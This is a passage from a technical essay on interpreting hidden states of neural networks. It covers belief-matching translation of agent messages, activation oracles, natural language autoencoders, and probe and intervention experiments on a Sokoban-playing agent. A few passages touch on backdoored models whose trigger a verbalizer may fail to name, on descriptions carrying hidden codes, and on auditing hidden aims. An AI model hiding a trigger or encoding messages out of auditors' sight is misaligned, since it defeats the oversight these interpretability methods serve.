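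The sum runs over everything a might have observed. The formula is Bayes' rule, which lets a listener who knows how likely the speaker is to send z in each situation reason back from z to the situation. Andreas and colleagues accept that neither people nor agents generally compute this distribution explicitly. It describes what an ideal listener could learn from the message.

To compare a vector z with a phrase z′, they use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two beliefs:

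D_KL(β ‖ β′) = Σ β log(β / β′)

It is zero if the beliefs are identical, and infinite if the phrase rules out a situation that the vector leaves open. The score of a translation is the expected divergence,

q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) | z, z′ ]

where the average gives most weight to situations in which both messages are likely. The translation of z is the phrase with the lowest q.

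Calculating q exactly would require covering every possible pair of observations, so they estimate it by sampling. They draw a pair of observations from the game and add several distractors, which are other observations that a might have made given what b sees. For the true observation and each distractor, they estimate how likely the agent is to send z and how likely a person is to say z′. The first set of likelihoods comes from a small network trained to imitate the agent's messages, and the second from another small network fitted to records of people's descriptions or messages. They rescale each set to sum to 1, which gives two beliefs, and include the divergence between them in the average.

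In the corridor, the final value of h can serve as a message to a listener who knows nothing else, so q is a single divergence. A value of +1 induces the belief (0.8, 0.2) over left and right. We would need data on how people use English phrases to determine the beliefs those phrases induce, but suppose "probably left" induces (0.75, 0.25) and "certainly left" induces (0.98, 0.02). The divergences, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), are as follows:

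| Phrase | Divergence from h = +1 | Divergence from h = +3 |
|---|---|---|
| "probably left" | 0.007 | 0.225 |
| "certainly left" | 0.298 | 0.001 |

The two values get different translations even though they lead to the same turn. "Certainly left" is a poor translation of +1 because it implies only a 2 per cent chance of the alternative, which occurs in 20 per cent of runs with that value.

When the arms have colours, the choice of translation can depend on which situations the score is averaged over. Suppose the listener can see which arm is red. While the red arm is on the left, "probably left" and "probably in the red arm" both score 0.007 as translations of the colour policy's +1. If the arms swap, "probably in the red arm" still scores 0.007, but "probably left" scores 0.67. A translator who samples both layouts will therefore choose "probably in the red arm", while one who samples only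 the original layout has no reason to prefer either phrase.

### Matching beliefs or matching behaviour

Andreas and colleagues consider another definition, in which a message means the behaviour it produces in the listener. They show how the two definitions differ using a game with three shapes: a large one with few sides, a large hexagon, and a small one with many sides. The speaker knows which shape is the target, and the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match its size. One language has a name for every shape, while the other has only the words "few" and "many", for the number of sides.

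A translator has to put "hexagon" into the second language. "Many" leaves the listener undecided between the hexagon and the small shape, which is a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats. "Few" rules out the hexagon, so its divergence is infinite. A translator that matches beliefs therefore chooses "many", but a listener who hears it can only guess which lever to pull. A translator that matches behaviour chooses "few", which gives the listener a false belief about the target that leads her to pull the correct lever, "large".

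They chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to understand the agents as well as cooperate with them. The false translation also works only for one pair of levers. If the next game rewards the listener for judging the number of sides, she will fail if she relies on "few".

They also proved a limit on how much reward is lost when translation matches beliefs. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the listener always takes the action with the highest expected reward given her belief. If q is at most D, translation lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). The proof uses the total variation distance δ, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to any event. A listener with a slightly wrong belief may overrate the action she chooses by up to δ and underrate a better one by up to δ, so she loses at most 2δ in expected reward. By Pinsker's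 inequality, δ is at most √(D/2), so the loss is at most √(2D).

The guarantee is loose. The formula allows a reward loss of up to 0.12 for translating +1 as "probably left" and up to 0.77 for "certainly left", but neither translation loses any reward, because the listener turns left in both cases. For "many", the formula gives 1.18, which exceeds the largest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing in the shapes game. The formula is informative only when D is below half a nat.

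### Colours, birds and cars

Andreas and colleagues tested their method on the driving game and on two reference games, in which the speaker has to identify one of two colours or one of two bird photographs. A listener received a translated message along with two situations and had to guess which one the speaker was in. The researchers compared belief matching with a random choice of phrase and with a "direct" method, which picks the phrase that people most often use in the situations where the agent sends the vector.

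| Game and direction | Random | Direct | Belief matching | Shared language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours, agent to human | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Colours, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Birds, agent to human | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Birds, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Driving, agent to human | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.77 |
| Driving, human to agent | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

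The last column shows how well the listener does with messages from a speaker of its own kind. The "human" listener is a simple statistical model of how people use the phrases. It agreed with real people 83 per cent of the time on the colour game and 77 per cent on the other two.

Belief matching did best in every row. In the colour game, the human model did slightly better with translated vectors than with people's own words, so the agents had apparently found a better way to describe colours, and the translation preserved it. The direct method tends to select common phrases whether or not they are informative, whereas belief matching can select a rare phrase that fits. This helps when people use different strategies. If some drivers report their position on the map and others report it relative to something else, belief matching can find the agent's strategy as long as at least one person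 shares it.

Driving was much harder, and 0.57 is not far above chance. In a second driving test, which measured behaviour, the researchers replayed recorded human games, translated the person's messages for the agent, and let the agent drive the other car. Belief matching earned an average reward of 1.54, against 1.49 for the direct method and 1.35 for random phrases. The completion rate was 0.67 for both belief matching and the direct method, and 0.64 for random phrases. Two agents using their own code earned 1.93 and had a completion rate of 0.71. Belief matching's advantage over the direct method is too small to show that better translation improves driving. The replayed person also couldn't react to the agent, so the test covers only translation from human to agent.

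These results concern the agents' messages. Each agent also had a separate private memory, a GRU state of 256 units, which nobody translated. This memory influenced which message the agent sent, but the researchers simplified by training their imitation network on the observation alone. To translate the memory itself, an interpreter could use the estimate of p(x | h) from recorded runs as its meaning. Matching that meaning to English would take more work, because she would need enough human descriptions of the same situations to learn what each phrase leads a listener to believe.

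### Models that answer questions about activations

A fixed stock of phrases limits any translator, and a language model can write new ones. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, developed a method called LatentQA, which Pan and colleagues had introduced the year before. They copy a language model, insert activations from the original into the copy's prompt, and ask the copy a question about them in English. At each placeholder in the prompt, where the copy's own activation is h, they add the inserted vector v after scaling it to the same length:

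h′ = h + ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

The copy, or activation oracle, learns from about a million examples with known answers. Some are questions about instructions the original model had received, some are yes-or-no questions about a text, and in others the oracle must supply up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came before or after the activations.

An oracle is in effect a probe that answers in sentences, and it shares the probe's main weakness, which is that it may work out the answer itself. It could recover the text the original model was reading and answer from that, without finding anything the model had inferred. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with models trained on biographies of 100 invented people. The prompt contained only a person's name, so details such as a favourite food had to come from the model's own knowledge. Oracles for open-weight models answered about 14 per cent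 of such questions correctly, compared with about 5 per cent for an untrained copy. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent, but training made no clear difference there. In another test, the models had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method.

These scores show that oracles recover something beyond the text, but that most of their answers to these questions were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because nobody trained it to express doubt. The question may also suggest an answer. An interpreter can guard against this by rewording the question and asking it about activations from unrelated situations. If the answer stays the same whatever the activations are, it came from the question.

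### Descriptions that have to rebuild the activation

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the question. Their system has two parts, both made from the language model under study. A verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a description z, and a reconstructor reads only the description and tries to reproduce h. Training rewards the pair for keeping the squared distance between h and its reconstruction small. The researchers report the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average activation and 1 if it reproduces every activation exactly. This fraction reached 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models.

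This objective does not require the descriptions to be readable or true. In some early experiments, they became garbled while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both parts on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They then penalize the verbalizer for straying from the style of those summaries.

In the corridor example, a verbalizer can score well even if its descriptions are incomplete or wrong. Suppose it uses only the words "left", for positive final values of h, and "right", for negative ones. The best reconstructor returns the average value for each word, +2.04 or −2.04, and explains 81 per cent of the variance. This is about as good as the published systems, although the descriptions omit the difference between +1 and +3. If the verbalizer swapped the two words, the reconstructor would learn the reversed code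 and the score would still be 81 per cent, even though every description would be wrong. Belief matching would detect the swap because it compares each word with how people use it.

In practice, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also scale every activation to length 1. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward as −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the activation and its reconstruction, so only direction counts. In the corridor, this scaling would turn +1 and +3 into the same number. Transformers rescale activations before each layer processes them, so discarding length may lose little information there. But a recurrent policy may store its confidence in a vector's length, which some small GRUs use to store positions. It would be safer to keep the length when adapting the method to recurrent policies.

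A policy that has learned only to walk through mazes raises another difficulty, because a copy of it can't write descriptions. The interpreter would have to use a separate language model as the verbalizer and train it on captions generated from the simulator. The language model's own knowledge of how mazes usually look could then end up in the descriptions.

### Detecting a fluent but unfaithful description

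In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies a state, not whether the description is true. They imagine a description that says a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and represents the model's decision to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the state. If so, one could delete the claim about softening bad news without affecting the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would affect the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstructed vector.

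They compare this with Frege's distinction between reference and sense. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both refer to Texas, but only the first helps explain how a model gets from Dallas to Austin when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A reconstructor that recovered only Texas would score both phrases equally. The objection seems right about the score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not rely on the score alone.

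One of their checks was for hidden codes. The verbalizer might learn to signal through word order or odd phrasing, so that the description works for the reconstructor but means something else to people. They paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the usable information is in the ordinary meaning of the words. This test would miss the swapped corridor code, because translating "right" into French preserves the error.

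When the verbalizer's individual claims were checked against the text the model had been reading, a substantial share were false, and this share stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about specifics, such as names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true.

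Claims about the text can be checked against it, but claims about what the model thinks or intends have no similar check, so the researchers advise reading descriptions for themes and confirming them by other means. In one test, they took a description of a half-finished rhyme and replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", making matching changes throughout. They then reconstructed an activation from each version and added the difference to the model's activation. The model rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit" in roughly half of the attempts. Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits show a causal connection, but point out that when a similar edit changes "rewarded" to "penalized", the state it affects could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards a certain output. They add that independent confirmation is easiest for ordinary behaviour and hardest for hidden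 aims, which are what auditors most want to find.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, built tests in which the correct answer about the model is known. In one, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, answered a series of multiple-choice questions. Each question had a mark beside the correct option, except the last, which had the mark beside a wrong one. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again. If the answer changed, the mark had misled the model, and a faithful description ought to reveal this. Scores on this test stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 rounds of training. Scores on two other tests, about the historical period of a text and the method behind a mathematical answer, rose early and then fell while reconstruction continued to improve. Better reconstruction therefore does not always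 mean a more informative description.

They also tried rewarding the verbalizer for claims that a judge model could verify and penalizing it for false ones. A short final phase of this training made checkable claims more accurate. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged, presumably because vague claims are rarely false.

A verbalizer for a recurrent policy should not be rewarded for making true claims about the maze, even though a simulator could check them all. In the corridor run that ended at −1 with the goal on the left, the faithful description of the policy's state is "probably right", which is false of the maze. A verbalizer rewarded for truth would learn to correct the policy's errors, if it could detect them, instead of reporting them. It is better to compare the description with all the runs that lead to the same state, as belief matching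 does, because then 20 per cent of the runs described as "probably right" should have the goal on the left.

### Reasoning in vectors

Some language models reason by passing a vector from one step to the next instead of writing out intermediate words, which makes them resemble a recurrent policy. The methods above depend on text, which these intermediate steps don't produce. Oracles learn mostly from questions that the text answers, verbalizers start from summaries of it, and most confirmed errors are about it.

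Bazzani and Mossing's mathematics test comes close to this case. They told Qwen3-8B to answer problems with only a number, so that any working had to happen inside the network, and then verbalized the last activation before the answer. A judge model checked whether the description mentioned a technique, such as Vieta's formula, that was plausible for the problem and the answer. A verbalizer that recognised only the type of problem could pass by guessing the usual technique. An implausible description of the computation could still be correct, which is why *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, does not call such descriptions false.

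A model that reasons in recurrent vectors would allow a stricter test, because its steps depend on one another. If a description gives the running total as 12 and the next step as adding 5, the next description should give 17. A verbalizer that guesses plausible techniques from the problem would have trouble producing consistent intermediate values, especially for problems with unusual numbers. Consistency would not prove the descriptions faithful, since a capable verbalizer might recover the problem from the first vector and solve it on its own.

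### When no English phrase matches

Belief matching always returns a phrase, even when every phrase fits badly. "Many" was the best available translation of "hexagon", but it was a poor one, with a score of 0.69 nats. An interpreter should report this score with the translation, because "the state means many-sided" and "many-sided is the closest word we have" are different claims.

Often the only problem is that the stock of phrases is too small. The birds game allowed 50 two-word phrases, and Andreas and colleagues left building new messages from parts to later work. If the language with "few" and "many" also had a word for "large", "large and many-sided" would identify the hexagon exactly. There may be no everyday adverb that fits a belief of 64/65, but the English phrase "64 to 1 in favour of left" does. Natural language autoencoders can write combinations of this kind, and *Verbalizing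 Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* reports, based on word-analogy tests, that the mapping from activations to text has compositional structure.

A phrase may also exist but be too long to use. A policy searching for a key in a room of 64 cells could hold a different probability for each cell. A sentence listing 63 of them would translate the state exactly, because they determine the last one, but few readers would learn much from it. A plan of the room, shaded by probability, would give the same information in a more readable form. It would resemble the mouse's map that Chalmers describes. An interpretation doesn't have to be in words, as long as it fixes the conditions under which the state would be true.

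Sometimes the verbalizer fails to describe something that could be expressed in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with an implanted backdoor, a secret trigger for bad behaviour, cannot put the trigger into words even though other methods can detect it. A description that doesn't mention a trigger is therefore weak evidence that there is none. The 20 to 40 per cent of variance that their descriptions leave unexplained could include such information, or it could be detail that a longer description or a better reconstructor would recover.

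A hidden state is hardest to translate when it groups situations in a way people never have. Training rewards a policy for acting well, and the distinctions that help it do so may not match any that English speakers draw. An interpreter can still list the worlds in which the state would be true. If the list follows a pattern people can learn, she can coin a word for it and teach the word with examples. She can then test the word like any other, by checking whether it leads people to form the same belief about a new situation as the state produces in the policy.

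## Testing whether the policy acts on what the state says

A phrase can be a good translation of a hidden state even if the state has no effect on what the policy does. Counted runs, probes and belief matching do not test for such an effect. To test for use, which is Harding's second criterion, an interpreter has to intervene on the state. The interpreter changes the state's content, writes down what the policy should do if it acts on the new content, and then runs the policy.

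### Information the policy ignores

Suppose a corridor policy has two units. One adds up the signals as before, but its weight to the readout is zero. The other keeps only the latest signal, and the policy turns left if that signal is positive and right if it is negative. A linear probe trained on both units will put all its weight on the sum, because once the sum is known, the latest signal gives no further information about the goal. The probe picks the correct side in 89.6 per cent of runs, yet it doesn't use the only unit that controls the turn. Changing the sum from +3 to −3 has no effect on the turn, whereas changing the sign of the other unit reverses it every time.

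The policy here reaches the goal in only 80 per cent of runs. It would do better if it acted on the sum, so the success rate suggests that it doesn't. Often the success rate gives no such evidence. For example, a policy could store the sum twice and read only one copy, and its success rate would then match the probe's accuracy for either copy.

Training can easily leave information in the hidden state that the agent does not use to choose actions. Many agents compute both an action and an estimate of future reward from the same hidden state. The estimate guides training, but the trained agent does not need it to choose an action, so some of what a probe finds may be used only to compute the estimate.

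Silencing a unit is a weaker test than changing its content. If the interpreter sets a unit to zero and the policy fails more often, she learns that the policy depends on the unit, but her interpretation of the unit could still be wrong. A wrong interpretation is less likely to predict the specific effect of changing the content. If +1 in the original corridor policy means that the goal is on the left, then writing −1 just before the turn should send the agent right.

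*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) says that a network causally represents a plan if it meets two conditions. First, a simple model, such as a linear probe, must be able to predict the agent's future actions from the network's activations. Second, if the activations are changed so that the model predicts different actions, the agent must take those actions instead.

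### Sokoban and the DRC agent

Sokoban is a puzzle in which an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on a board with walls. The agent can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push, such as one into a corner, can make a level unsolvable. The agent in these experiments is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its training is model-free, meaning that it receives no explicit model of how moves change the board.

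A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose state is arranged as a grid. The DRC has three ConvLSTM layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board. A channel is one of these numbers taken across all the squares. The network updates each square mainly from the squares next to it, and it runs all three layers three times before each move. Each run through the three layers is called a "tick".

The agent sees the whole board at every step, so unlike the blind navigation agents, it does not need memory to keep track of hidden facts. Its hidden state seems to hold a plan that it is still working out. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made their agent wait for five steps before its first move, and the plans they read from its state became more accurate with the extra computation. In levels where an obvious first push would block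 a corridor, the agent had to wait longer when the corridor was longer. It solved at least half of the levels with the shortest corridors without waiting, but needed three extra steps to solve at least half of those with the longest.

Bush and colleagues probed for two properties of each square. The agent approach direction is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the box push direction is the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label them only after the episode ended.

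Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, averaged over the five values. For each value, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct with the share of squares with that value that it identifies. A linear probe given only the 32 numbers at a square scored about 0.85 for the agent's direction in the third layer and 0.93 for the box direction in the second. Probes given the contents of the square on the board instead of those numbers scored 0.23 and 0.25.

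Adding the eight neighbouring squares to each probe's input doubled the scores of the board probes but raised those of the hidden-state probes by only 0.01 to 0.08. The information about a square is therefore mostly at that square's own position in the state, which makes it easier to edit.

### Steering the agent onto the longer route

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent could walk either route to the region with the boxes. In the other, it could push one box along either route to a target. They designed 25 levels for each set, then rotated and reflected each one to make eight versions, for a total of 200 levels per set. Without intervention, the agent took the short route.

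A linear probe has a vector w for each value it can predict, and adding w to the state at a square makes the probe more likely to predict that value there. The researchers added the vector for "never" to every square of the short route, at every step. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route, until the agent had passed it or pushed the box off it. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar length instead.

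| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are good evidence that the network uses the plan, because the researchers edited only the first square of the long route. The network had to work out the remaining squares itself, and in the published examples the probes read a connected plan along them. The probe readings at the edited squares are not evidence, because the edit changes them by construction.

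Another set of levels tested whether the network infers a consequence from edited content. In each level, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. Without edits, the agent made this mistake in all 200 of these levels.

The researchers then added the vector for "the agent will step here" at the corridor entrance. They added nothing about the box, but the agent can't walk through the entrance while the box is there. When they made this edit in the second layer, the agent often pushed the box out of the way and solved the level. The language model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome failed a test of this kind when it did not name the tower among the things Rome has.

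In the third layer, by contrast, editing the box's direction worked much better than editing the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between the two plans in the second layer or between the second and third, so an edit to the agent's path in the third layer comes too late for the network to check it against the box plan. An interpreter who tried only one layer could have concluded that the policy does not use this information.

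### A probe that predicts but does not steer

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test in 2024 on a DRC that they had trained themselves. They used standard levels from the hardest set instead of levels designed for the purpose, and tried to change single moves at many points in an episode. To raise the probe's score for a direction to a chosen value α, they made the smallest change to the state h that would do it:

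h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

Here p is the probe's vector for the direction. They set the scores for the other values to zero. The average column below gives the share of attempts in which the agent's behaviour changed as intended. For the best-case column, they tried all three alternative directions in each situation and counted a success if any worked without trapping a box.

| Probe | F1 score (%) | Average effect | Best case |
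|---|---|---|---|
| Box direction | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent direction | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicts slightly better than the probe for the agent's direction but steers the agent slightly worse, and neither steers it much. A score above 70 is therefore weak evidence that an edit along the probe's vector will change what the agent does.

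The box-direction probe does steer the agent. Part of the gap between its two figures arises because the agent tended not to follow edits that would have led to bad moves, such as pushing a box into an obvious dead end. This suggests that the network combines the edited content with other information about the board before it acts. An interpreter who counts every such case as a failure will underestimate how much the policy uses the state.

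The two groups appear to disagree about the agent's direction. Bush and colleagues steered the agent's route in more than 90 per cent of levels and the box's route less often, while Taufeeque and colleagues found the reverse. The groups studied different networks and measured different things, whole routes in the first case and single moves in the second. Those differences could explain the disagreement, but a later study of the second network suggests a more specific reason.

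### Path channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the network's 96 channels one by one, without probes. They found 20 that track where boxes will go, each for one direction, and 10 that do the same for the agent. Another 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 the path channels. Of the other 37, eight hold the agent's next move and eight mark the positions of targets, boxes or the agent. The researchers left the remaining 21 unlabeled because they found no clear pattern in them.

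To test whether the path channels store the plan, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the last observation. This lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent when done to the 59 path channels, and by 10.5 per cent when done to the 37 others. Because the groups differ in size, the researchers also did this to 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share still fell by 41.3 per cent.

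They then used the labels to edit channels, to try to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take. They counted success with any alternative move, as in the earlier paper's best case.

| Channels edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Next move, spread over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent movement together | 88.1% |
| Box movement | 86.3% |
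| Agent movement | 53.2% |

Editing the next-move channels steers the network almost perfectly, yet ablating the group they belong to reduced performance by only 10.5 per cent. These results are compatible because the ablation removed only stored information, and the network recomputes its next move at every step. The highest intervention score also does not identify the most interesting content. The readout takes the action from these channels, so editing them is close to choosing the action by hand, and an interpreter learns almost nothing from it about plans for boxes.

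Taufeeque and colleagues describe the 21 unlabelled channels as not very useful. For the same reason, the small drop supports this only for memory between steps. The channels' activity is also not just noise, since a linear model based on the board and the agent's future moves predicted it with a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.66 for the box-movement channels.

The researchers' explanation for the weak effect of the agent-movement channels is that these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test included moves on which it was pushing one. The network's wiring fits this explanation. When the plan is to push a box, the agent-movement channels copy the box plan, shifted by one square to where the agent has to stand, so editing them leaves the box plan itself unchanged.

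If they are right, the conflict with the results of Bush and colleagues largely disappears. In the levels built to test the agent's route, the agent chooses between the two paths before it reaches any box, when its own movement channels should affect what it does. Repeating the single-move edits only on moves where the agent pushes nothing would test this directly.

The explanation does not account for the difference between the channels (53.2 per cent) and the agent-direction probe (20.7 per cent). Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes gave weight both to path channels and to channels that only correlate with them. Training rewards a probe for predicting well, so it will use any channel that helps, and part of an edit along its vector then goes to channels that have no influence on the move. In the two-unit corridor policy, which is an extreme case, the probe's whole vector lies along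 the unused unit.

### How the rest of the network uses the plan

Because single channels carry the plan, the researchers could trace how the weights between channels extend it. A path grows one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations. When a path runs into an obstacle, these activations spread back along the path and erase its last squares. When two directions compete at the same square, their channels suppress each other until only one direction remains.

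Interventions supported this account too. At one dead end, the researchers forced the negative activation to be positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated the change in 512 levels, at points where a path had been shrinking next to a negative square. This prevented the shrinking in 85.1 per cent of cases for channels that hold long-term plans and 48.9 per cent for short-term ones. Short-term channels also turn negative when one direction suppresses another, which may explain the lower figure.

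In another experiment they wrote two unfinished plans into the starting state, one for a route of 13 squares and one for a route of 7, each missing its last two squares. The network completed both and took the longer route. When the long plan was missing three squares and the short one two, the network took the shorter route. The network usually prefers short routes, but apparently only because a short path takes fewer updates to connect. Ordinary runs would not have revealed this, because the shorter path nearly always connects first.

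The 2024 paper used a probe to look for a representation of a plan's value, found none, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search by comparing plans. The later work found competing paths and a mechanism that selects among them by activation strength. A failed value probe is therefore weak evidence that a network does not compare plans, because the comparison may take a form the probe was not designed to detect.

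The policy may also act on how complete its plan is. Early in a level, the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the plan was less accurate than usual when such a circle began, and that it improved faster during the circle than at comparable moments. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. This evidence comes from behaviour and timing. To test whether the state of the plan itself triggers the circling, one could write a finished plan into the hidden state at the start. If it does, the agent should set off at once.

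The 2025 paper reports similar path channels and similar weights for extending paths in four more DRCs trained from different random starting weights, and mutual suppression in most of them. An automatic procedure picked out the channels by how well each one predicted future moves. It found 28 to 36 movement channels per network, compared with 38 in the original, where it agreed only moderately with the labels assigned by hand. But the replication covers only which channels exist and how they connect. The ablation and editing scores, which test whether the policy uses these channels, come from the original network alone.

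### The truth conditions of a single channel

The 2025 paper interprets a box-movement channel as a conditional. If the box-right channel is active at a square, it means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Bush and colleagues probed for a slightly different property, which has the value "right" only if a box will in fact leave the square in that direction. The two interpretations agree in most cases.

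| What happens after the channel becomes active | "If a box is here, it will go right" | "A box will leave here to the right" |
|---|---|---|
| A box on the square goes right | true | true |
| A box on the square goes up | false | false |
| A box stays on the square to the end | false | false |
| No box is ever on the square | true | false |

The last row matters because the network builds paths that it later abandons. On the second interpretation, the activation at every abandoned square was a false prediction. On the first, an activation at a square that no box reaches is true, but only trivially, because logicians count any conditional with a false first half as true. It would be true whatever the channel's direction was, so the conditional as it stands is too easy to satisfy.

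A stronger version would be that if a box were on this square, the agent would push it right. That can be false even if no box ever arrives, and an interpreter can test it by putting a box there and keeping the hidden state. She has to be quick, however, because the network also responds to the new board. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route in the middle of an episode, the agent formed a new plan within a few steps. (When they removed a wall and so opened a shorter route, it changed its plan in some levels but not in others.)

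A channel's content must also specify a time. Some channels predict moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others predict moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. Suppose one box will soon cross a square moving right, and another will later cross it moving down. The long-term channel for "down" is active at that square well before the first push, while the short-term channel for "down" stays inactive until the first box has gone. If "a box here will go down" referred to the next box, the long-term channel would be wrong until then, even though the agent later does what the channel indicates. A more accurate interpretation would be that a box will leave this square downwards about ten to fifty steps from now, or would if it were there.

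Activation strength also matters, because the channels for "down" and "right" can both be active at the box's square while the network is still choosing between two routes. At most one of the two conditionals can be true of the next push, so it seems better to treat weak activation as a candidate and assign the full content only once one direction has suppressed the other. These experiments leave open whether that content is a prediction about the box or an intention to push it.

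### When an intervention misleads

An edit may produce a state that never occurred in training, and the network's behaviour in that state may not reflect how it normally uses its state. Bush and colleagues found that edits succeeded less often when the added vectors were too small or too large. Editing more squares along the long route helped when the vectors were small but hurt when they were large. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise found that strong edits could make the agent act at random. A failed edit at a single strength therefore shows very little about whether the policy acts on what the state represents.

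An edit can also contradict the rest of the state. In the 2024 experiments, the researchers edited the state only at the square where the box or the agent was, and they suspect that the other squares still held the old plan. When they stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. A hidden state copied from a real run, as in the transplants into the Key-to-Door policy, avoids this problem, although it may still not match the new board.

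An edit that makes the agent act randomly can look successful. If an edit only made the agent choose among its four moves at random, each attempt to produce a given move would succeed 25 per cent of the time, and at least one of three independent attempts would succeed 58 per cent of the time. The agent-movement channels scored 53.2 per cent on a measure of this kind. That score may well reflect real steering, because when an edit fails, the agent often makes the move it was already going to make rather than a random one. Working out how much of the score to subtract would require testing random edits of the same size.

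In the route experiments, random control vectors sent the agent the long way about 30 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between vectors, with a standard deviation of more than 30 points. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route makes those squares less attractive to the agent. If so, part of the trained vectors' effect might also come from the disturbance and not from their content. The trained vectors did so much better that disturbance cannot be the whole explanation, but if the researchers had tested only one random vector, they could easily have overestimated or underestimated its effect.

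An edit may also succeed by changing a related content instead of the intended one. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors and edited only the long route, the edits succeeded less often in both sets of levels, and the drop was much larger for the agent's route than for the box's. So the agent's choice of path depended heavily on vectors that were supposed to mean "the agent will not step here". But the agent would avoid those squares just as reliably if the vectors meant "this square is blocked", and in the other DRC, obstacles produce negative values in the path channels.

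The two readings predict different behavior at a target square. An agent that pushes a box onto a target ends up next to the target, so it does not have to step on it. Suppose an interpreter adds the "never" vector for the agent's movement at such a square. If the vector means only that the agent will not step there, the agent should still push the box onto the target. If it means that the square is blocked, the agent should leave the box where it is or look for another target.

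## Telling a description of the world from an instruction to act

In the corridor run that ended at −1 with the goal on the left, the policy turned right and missed the goal. If −1 means "the goal is on the right", the state was false. If it means "turn right", the agent did so and nothing was wrong with the state. An instruction has satisfaction conditions, which are the conditions under which it has been carried out, rather than truth conditions. An interpreter who mistakes an instruction for a description will therefore report errors that the policy never made. Interventions that change what the agent does don't show which kind of content a state has, because they are consistent with both.

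### Direction of fit

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, explains the difference between a description and an instruction with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. The same list of groceries can be a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list doesn't match the contents of the bag, the error is in the bag when it's a shopping list and in the list when it's an inventory. John Searle and other philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. *Millikan's teleosemantic machinery* restates it in terms of a sign's producer and consumer, which in a recurrent policy are the earlier and later steps. The producer of a description has to make the sign match the world, while the consumer of an instruction has to make the world match the sign.

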